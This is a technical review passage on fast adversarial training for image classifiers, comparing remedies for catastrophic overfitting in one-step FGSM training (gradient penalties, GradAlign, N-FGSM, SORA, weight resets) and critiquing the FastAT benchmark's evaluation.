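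Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same event. If the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, the loss can rise and fall again along the FGSM step, so the accounts based on nonlinearity and on a distorted boundary describe the same state. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest why the network enters that state, and Pan suggests why it doesn't leave.

Those last two accounts differ on what the network gains. If the collapse is a shortcut, it should make the training task easier and so lower the training loss. Pan found no such improvement. But FGSM accuracy doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18, and in their four-filter network the FGSM loss fell as the PGD loss rose about tenfold. Repeating Pan's line measurements with unsmoothed labels would help settle this. If the loss then falls clearly towards the collapsed weights, training is pushing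 the network there rather than letting it drift.

Under the backdoor account, the FGSM pattern is a trigger, so adding the pattern from a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck should make a collapsed network more likely to classify the truck as a cat. The other accounts don't predict this. If the loss is merely distorted around each image, a pattern made for one picture should have little effect on another.

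The order of these changes could separate the causes of the collapse from its consequences. The cosine Pan measured began to fall before robustness did, and curvature also rose early in the networks Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied. Measuring both every few batches in a single run, together with the loss halfway along the FGSM step and the strength of any class-wide pattern, would show which changes first.

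### When collapse does not occur

FGSM training usually doesn't collapse when the perturbation budget is small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, plain FGSM training did about as well as ten-step PGD training up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. A short training step helps even when the test budget is larger. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse on CIFAR-10 with a step of 4/255. The drawback is that the network never trains on the strongest perturbations it will face.

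On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat the run with different random seeds, so the reversal may have been due to chance.

One-step training is also much more stable when the network is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started with a Swin transformer (a newer type of image classifier) that other researchers had already trained for robustness. They fine-tuned it for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, using either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD. The table shows how many percentage points higher peak accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was with PGD fine-tuning than with FGSM fine-tuning.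 Linear probing means training only the final layer.

| Budget | All weights | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 12/255 | 3.2 | not given |
| 16/255 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| 32/255 | not given | 5.9 |

Peak accuracy can hide a later collapse, but Zhao and Bagchi also tracked accuracy throughout training. When they trained all the weights, they found no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, but they did at larger budgets. They give the onset as 12/255 in one passage and 16/255 in another. Linear probing stayed stable up to 32/255. Of two methods that train only a small share of the weights, one was stable up to 12/255 and the other up to 16/255.

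At 8/255, adding a random start or a penalty for misaligned gradients brought no real benefit. Averaged over several datasets, FGSM fine-tuning gave robust accuracy 0.4 points lower than PGD at 4/255 and 1.4 points lower at 8/255, and took about a quarter of the time. That comparison excludes the training that made the original network robust, which has to be done once.

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights helps because it limits how far the network's features can change. This is clearest in linear probing, where the final layer can reweight existing features but can't create a new noise-sensitive filter like the one in the four-filter network. When all the weights can change, a robust starting point may instead help because the network already has the harder clues that, according to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, FGSM training struggles to keep. Adding their class patterns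 to the Caltech256 images, with β close to ε, would test this. If the robust starting point protects the network, it should not collapse on patterns that make a network trained from scratch collapse.

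## 2019–2026: Repaired one-step training and gradient penalties compared

If one-step training collapses because the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, a natural remedy is to penalise that change during training. Earlier smoothing defences were mostly designed to flatten the network's output or loss at the training images. The newer penalties are designed to keep the loss close to linear for some distance around those images, so that one FGSM step finds nearly the worst perturbation.

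### Penalties on curvature

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM leaves out the curvature of the loss. Including it gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the input gradient and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives. Multiplying H by a small change δ gives the resulting change in the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, more than nine million, so computing all of it for every training image isn't practical.

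In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the length of Hz instead, for one chosen direction z at each image. Two gradients a short distance h apart are enough to estimate it:

Hz ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / h

They found that adversarial accuracy rose as curvature fell during training, and that the final loss surface looked much like that of an adversarially trained network. The overall size of the Hessian also fell, although the penalty covered only one direction per image.

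It isn't obvious why this should help, since a steep straight line has no curvature at all. The reason is that cross-entropy can't be negative. If the loss were exactly linear across the budget, it would fall by as much in one direction as it rises in the opposite one, so

L(x + δ) = 2L(x) − L(x − δ) ≤ 2L(x)

A clean loss of 0.3 would then limit the worst-case loss to 0.6, which is below log 2, so the model's answer would stay correct. Curvature raises this limit by about δᵀHδ.

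This argument holds only if curvature is low across the whole perturbation budget, but the penalty measures curvature only near the image. When the 100-input classifier's weights are multiplied by 100, its loss is almost flat around the image and curves only near the decision boundary. If h is very small, the penalty can miss that curvature.

### Local linearity and gradient alignment

A more direct measure compares the real loss with the straight-line estimate:

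| L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

Local linearity regularisation penalises this gap. In the earlier one-dimensional example, which FGSM training leaves uncorrected, the gap is 8 at the end of the step. In 2024, Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE, a version that needs less computation. You and Lee write in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025) that ELLE saves time by linking the penalty to the curvature of the loss.

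Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure of gradient alignment into a penalty called GradAlign. For a random change η within the budget, it adds the following term to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so this term doesn't make the loss flatter. In a linear two-class classifier, the gradient at every point is a multiple of the same weights, so the alignment is perfect however fragile the classifier is. The robustness therefore comes from FGSM training, and GradAlign only keeps the FGSM step accurate. Like the gradient penalties of 2017, it is slow because it differentiates through a gradient.

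Other penalties smooth the logits. NuAT, which Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, collects the differences between clean and adversarial logits for a whole batch in one matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. You and Lee derived a logit penalty from the cross-entropy loss itself. Let Δ be the change in the logits, F(x) the clean probabilities and e the ordinary label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Because cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the logits,

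L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δ·(F(x) − e) + ¼‖Δ‖²

For example, if the logits of a correct and a wrong class change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2, the true loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. You and Lee train on the bound first, then gradually shift to the ordinary adversarial loss, because the bound tends to overestimate the danger. They report that this makes existing one-step methods more robust and their loss surfaces smoother.

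The last term of the bound is the penalty from adversarial logit pairing. The bound holds only for the perturbation used in training, so it gives no protection against other perturbations if the FGSM step has become harmless.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Ross and Doshi-Velez had tested their gradient penalty on small greyscale images, and for years nobody got competitive results with such a penalty on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close to PGD training with one. They trained a Swin transformer only on clean images, using the loss

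0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The penalty added to the ordinary loss is 1.5 times the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts for a full FGSM step. Training lasted 100 epochs and started from a network that could already classify clean ImageNet photographs. The middle columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

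| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| 3-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At a budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. The gap between the two methods widened from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 points at the largest, as we would expect, since the penalty measures the slope only at the image. But PGD training used 4/255 throughout and might have done better at the smaller budgets if it had used them instead. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

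The evidence suggests that this defence doesn't rely on gradient masking, which is a natural concern for a method that shrinks the input gradient. The 51.6% figure comes from AutoAttack, which doesn't depend on the gradient alone. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

A network that merely becomes overconfident has small gradients on images it classifies correctly and very large ones on its mistakes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalised network often had small gradients on its mistakes too, more often than the PGD-trained network did. This suggests that the logits themselves had become less sensitive to the input.

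Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't include one-step training in their main experiments, though it is the closest alternative to their penalty in compute. They count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty and eight for 3-step PGD. FGSM training without clean images needs four.

They also tried to control the gradient's direction without limiting its size. In robust networks, the gradient is strongest along image edges, while in ordinary networks it is strongest in flat areas. Training a network to align its class gradients with the edges gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.8% on clean images. They take this as evidence that gradients that look meaningful to people can make a network robust. But the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" also had meaningful-looking gradients and very little robustness, so the 35.0% figure needs to be checked with an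 adaptive attack.

### Smooth activation functions

The success on ImageNet depended on the network's smooth activation function. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero and is constant everywhere else. A gradient penalty depends on these slopes, so with ReLU it provides no training signal about how close a unit is to its jump. Swin transformers use GELU, a similar function whose slope changes gradually. SiLU, another smooth function, multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

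To measure the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, briefly retrained it, and then applied each defence at 4/255:

| Activation function | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

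With ReLUs, the network lost clean accuracy at this penalty strength, but with GELU or SiLU, the penalty came within three points of PGD training. A poor optimiser or too high an initial learning rate also made training fail, even in smooth networks. Earlier researchers may therefore have rejected gradient penalties because of how they trained their networks.

Smooth activation functions can help one-step adversarial training too. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random-start FGSM at 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. At first they kept the ReLUs in the forward pass and used the slope of a smooth function only when computing gradients.

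| Use of the smooth slope in training | Clean | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| To find the perturbation | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| To update the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| For both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the same smooth function in the forward pass raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU raised it to 42.3%, with 69.7% accuracy on clean images. Keeping ReLUs and adding a second attack step gained only 0.6 points.

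Xie and colleagues also checked that smoothness itself was responsible. Some smooth functions, unlike ReLU, respond to negative inputs, but a smooth function that outputs zero for them still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They then tested ELU, a function that is smooth at one setting of its parameter. As they changed the setting to introduce a growing jump in the slope, robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%. A variant that stays smooth at every setting lost at most half a percentage point.

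Changing ReLU to SiLU added 9.3 points in Xie and colleagues' one-step training but only 1.8 points in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' PGD training, with the same type of network and the same budget. One-step training may gain more from better gradients because its attack relies on a single gradient. The tests also differed, and Xie and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results for ImageNet. In their AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10, softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, improved robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU improved it by 0.7, while SiLU and ELU made it considerably worse.

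Smooth activation functions also do not remove the need for safeguards against collapse. Xie and colleagues still used early stopping to avoid catastrophic overfitting when they scaled up to EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network, which reached 58.6% accuracy under PGD.

### Larger noise and abnormal examples

Penalties on curvature or alignment usually need extra gradients. Changing the one-step attack can be almost free. N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, draws its random starting change from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result afterwards:

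x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

If the noise reaches 2ε and the step is ε, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. The root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε, compared with 0.89ε for Wong and colleagues' random start. The network therefore trains on larger perturbations than those used to test it.

Another approach targets abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean image, as happens when FGSM corrects the network's mistake. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop in which training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. Lin adds a penalty based on the number of abnormal examples and on how the network's confidence and logits change for them. At 16/255, random-start training collapsed in the ninth epoch, but training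 with the penalty did not.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested collapsed networks with FGSM steps of different lengths. One network trained at 8/255 had low accuracy after a step of 2/255 but high accuracy after one of 6/255, and its accuracy rose and fell similarly for steps in the opposite direction. The network had adapted to particular step lengths. They argue that one-step training should vary the step and shorten it when the loss curves.

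Their method, SORA, estimates the best length from two gradients. Let p be the sign of the gradient g at the start of the step, and g′ the gradient at a distance α along it. If the loss along the step is a parabola, its highest point is at

α* = α / ( 1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁ )

In the one-dimensional example, the slope falls from 8/ε at the image to 4/ε at a distance of ε/4. The ratio is 0.5, so α* is (ε/4)/(1 − 0.5) = ε/2, which is where the loss peaks. If the slope doesn't change, the ratio is 1 and the formula gives the longest step allowed.

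Training already computes g to find the perturbation, and it can obtain g′ in the backward pass that updates the weights, but that is too late for the current batch. Teymourian and colleagues keep a moving average of the ratio and use it for the next batch, assuming that the weights and images differ little from one batch to the next. They replace α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02, about 5/255, and cap the step at 16/255, so the step starts to shrink when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. They then draw a random step between zero and α* for each pixel value and don't clip the result back to the budget.

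On CIFAR-10 the formula chose the longest step almost throughout, so SORA behaved much like training with large unclipped noise. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images with fine textures, it kept adjusting the step. The results at 8/255 were:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
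| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples both worked on ImageNet-100 and failed on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues, who invented SORA, used the best settings from earlier work for each competing method instead of tuning them for every dataset. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. Because they were testing their own method against others, the results need an independent test.

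On PathMNIST, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the adaptive step and to 34.1% with clipping. Removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it only to 45.4%. The paper presents varying the perturbation from pixel to pixel as an important part of the method, but it seems to have contributed very little on this dataset.

The same two gradients also give early warning of a collapse. In one run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between them began to fall at batch 3,775, but accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. This fits the gradual loss of alignment that Pan saw before a collapse.

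### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy resets the weights and keeps the attack unchanged. The running average of the weights often stays robust during a collapse, so it can serve as a backup. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If the current weights score more than eight points below their best result so far, it replaces them with the running average. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

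Pan chose eight points because healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of every collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6. One run ended with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack when the threshold was eight. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

Pan combined the resets with a training method that computes the cross-entropy loss on clean images and penalizes both the squared difference between clean and adversarial logits, as in logit pairing, and the nuclear norm of that difference, as in NuAT. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets, but none of the four collapsed with them, and these averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

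The resets can't explain all four successes, because only one run triggered any. One of the two random seeds that had previously collapsed now finished without a reset. Pan notes that small changes to the measuring code can alter which runs collapse, and that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The run that was reset is better evidence that resets help, because a reset at a fixed epoch also saved it.

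The method also needs an average that stays robust. When Pan applied it to plain FGSM training, the average drifted along with the weights, and accuracy reached only 38.3%.

### The FastAT benchmark

The original tests of these remedies used different networks, training schedules and speed-up techniques. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 training methods in one program. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at 8/255, with three random seeds and no extra data. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out images under a ten-step PGD attack, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. The table shows nine of the methods. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

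| Training | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 |
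| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

LIET is designed to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET and three other methods in the benchmark.

Models trained with N-FGSM and GradAlign are almost equally robust, but GradAlign takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took about ten hours, two hours longer than PGD training, and produced a less robust model than PGD with averaged weights. GradAlign's explicit alignment penalty is therefore hard to justify when N-FGSM achieves almost the same robustness by adding extra noise.

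### Do one-step methods match PGD training?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The conclusion depends on the PGD baseline. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 14 of the 19 fast methods beat ordinary PGD training by at least a percentage point, but none beats PGD training with averaged weights.

Weight averaging improves PGD training by 6.2 points and adds almost nothing to its running time. Pan and Yao state that every method used weight averaging, yet they list PGD training with and without it. If the one-step methods did use it, only the averaged PGD network is a fair comparison. Both NuAT and N-FGSM are then good trade-offs, though neither matches PGD. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of PGD in 42% of the time, while N-FGSM scores 2.7 points lower in 28% of the time.

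The ranking differed on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, averaged PGD training reached 26.9% under AutoAttack and LIET 26.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET reached 19.9% and averaged PGD training 19.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. NuAT, the best fast method on CIFAR-10, reached only 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

Pan's later method with resets is the most likely to have overtaken averaged PGD. It reached 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny ImageNet, in about half the time of PGD training. No resets occurred in these runs, so the gains come from the two logit penalties. Pan tried several penalty strengths on each dataset and kept the best, which may account for part of the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100.

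The comparison also depends on the attack. LIET beats averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but loses to it by half a point under AutoAttack. Most of the one-step methods in the table lose about five or six points when AutoAttack replaces 50-step PGD, compared with 3.7 for averaged PGD training.

The benchmark also trained every network with smoothed labels, at a strength that usually means a target of 0.64 for the correct class. Naseer and colleagues' masked networks also combined smoothed labels with one-step training, but their smoothing was much stronger, so the masking may be slight here. Running their guided attack on the benchmark's networks would show whether the remaining gap to PGD training is as small as it looks.

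### How checkpoint selection can hide a collapse

Plain FGSM training scored 37.3% in the benchmark, with little variation between runs, although it normally collapses to about 0% at 8/255. The method was still unstable, since the weights collapsed in all three of Pan's runs with the same settings. The benchmark scored the averaged weights, which deteriorate later than the unaveraged ones, and used a checkpoint from before they deteriorated. Its score therefore measures how good a network can be recovered from a run, not whether training remained stable.

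Selection can also pick a collapsed network, because it keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD, and a distorted loss can make that attack fail. Pan reports one selected network with 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD directions was only 0.055, which would have revealed the collapse.

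Another collapsed run had a healthy cosine of 0.85 and 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, but only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test images. Pan thinks the network had memorised the distribution of the held-out images. That explanation is uncertain because the attacks differed as well as the images, and ten steps may have been too few.

ELLE's results look like another case. Its average accuracy fell from 47.2% under 50-step PGD to 32.5% under AutoAttack, and the standard deviation rose from 8.8 to 25.3 points. Three similar runs can't produce such a spread. If we assume that two runs had about the same accuracy and the remaining one was lower, the averages and standard deviations imply roughly these figures:

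| Attack | Two similar runs | Remaining run |
|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 53% | 47% |
| 20-step PGD | 52% | 42% |
| 50-step PGD | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

The remaining run would have lost accuracy with every increase in the number of steps and had almost none left under AutoAttack, which is the pattern of a masked gradient. This reconstruction depends on an assumption about the individual runs, and confirming it would require their separate results. Even without it, the gap and the spread are strong reasons not to trust the PGD figure. ELLE's penalty is supposed to keep the loss nearly linear, and on Tiny ImageNet its three runs agreed closely, at 18.8% under AutoAttack.

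Kim, Lee and Lee's method, based on the distorted decision boundary, shows a more consistent gap. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 51.5% under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack, with standard deviations of only 0.5 and 1.6 points. All three runs seem to have been partly robust and partly masked.

### Larger budgets, larger networks and other norms

The benchmark compares the remedies only at an L∞ budget of 8/255, on 18-layer networks and images no larger than 64 pixels a side. Collapse becomes more likely as the budget grows, so a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at 16/255. Lin's run at the larger budget shows that a penalty on abnormal examples can prevent collapse, but it doesn't compare the main remedies under equal conditions.

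The evidence for larger networks comes from separate experiments. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a transformer and Xie and colleagues used an EfficientNet, both with ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. Neither experiment compared N-FGSM, GradAlign and NuAT on the same network. A remedy that works on one dataset may not work on another, since N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST at the same budget at which it works on CIFAR-10.

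The benchmark has no results for L2 budgets. The best single step under an L2 limit follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Noise, clipping and step size therefore have different effects, so each remedy would need to be tuned and tested again. Pan and Yao have released their code, which should make it fairly easy to repeat the comparison with an L2 attack or a larger budget.
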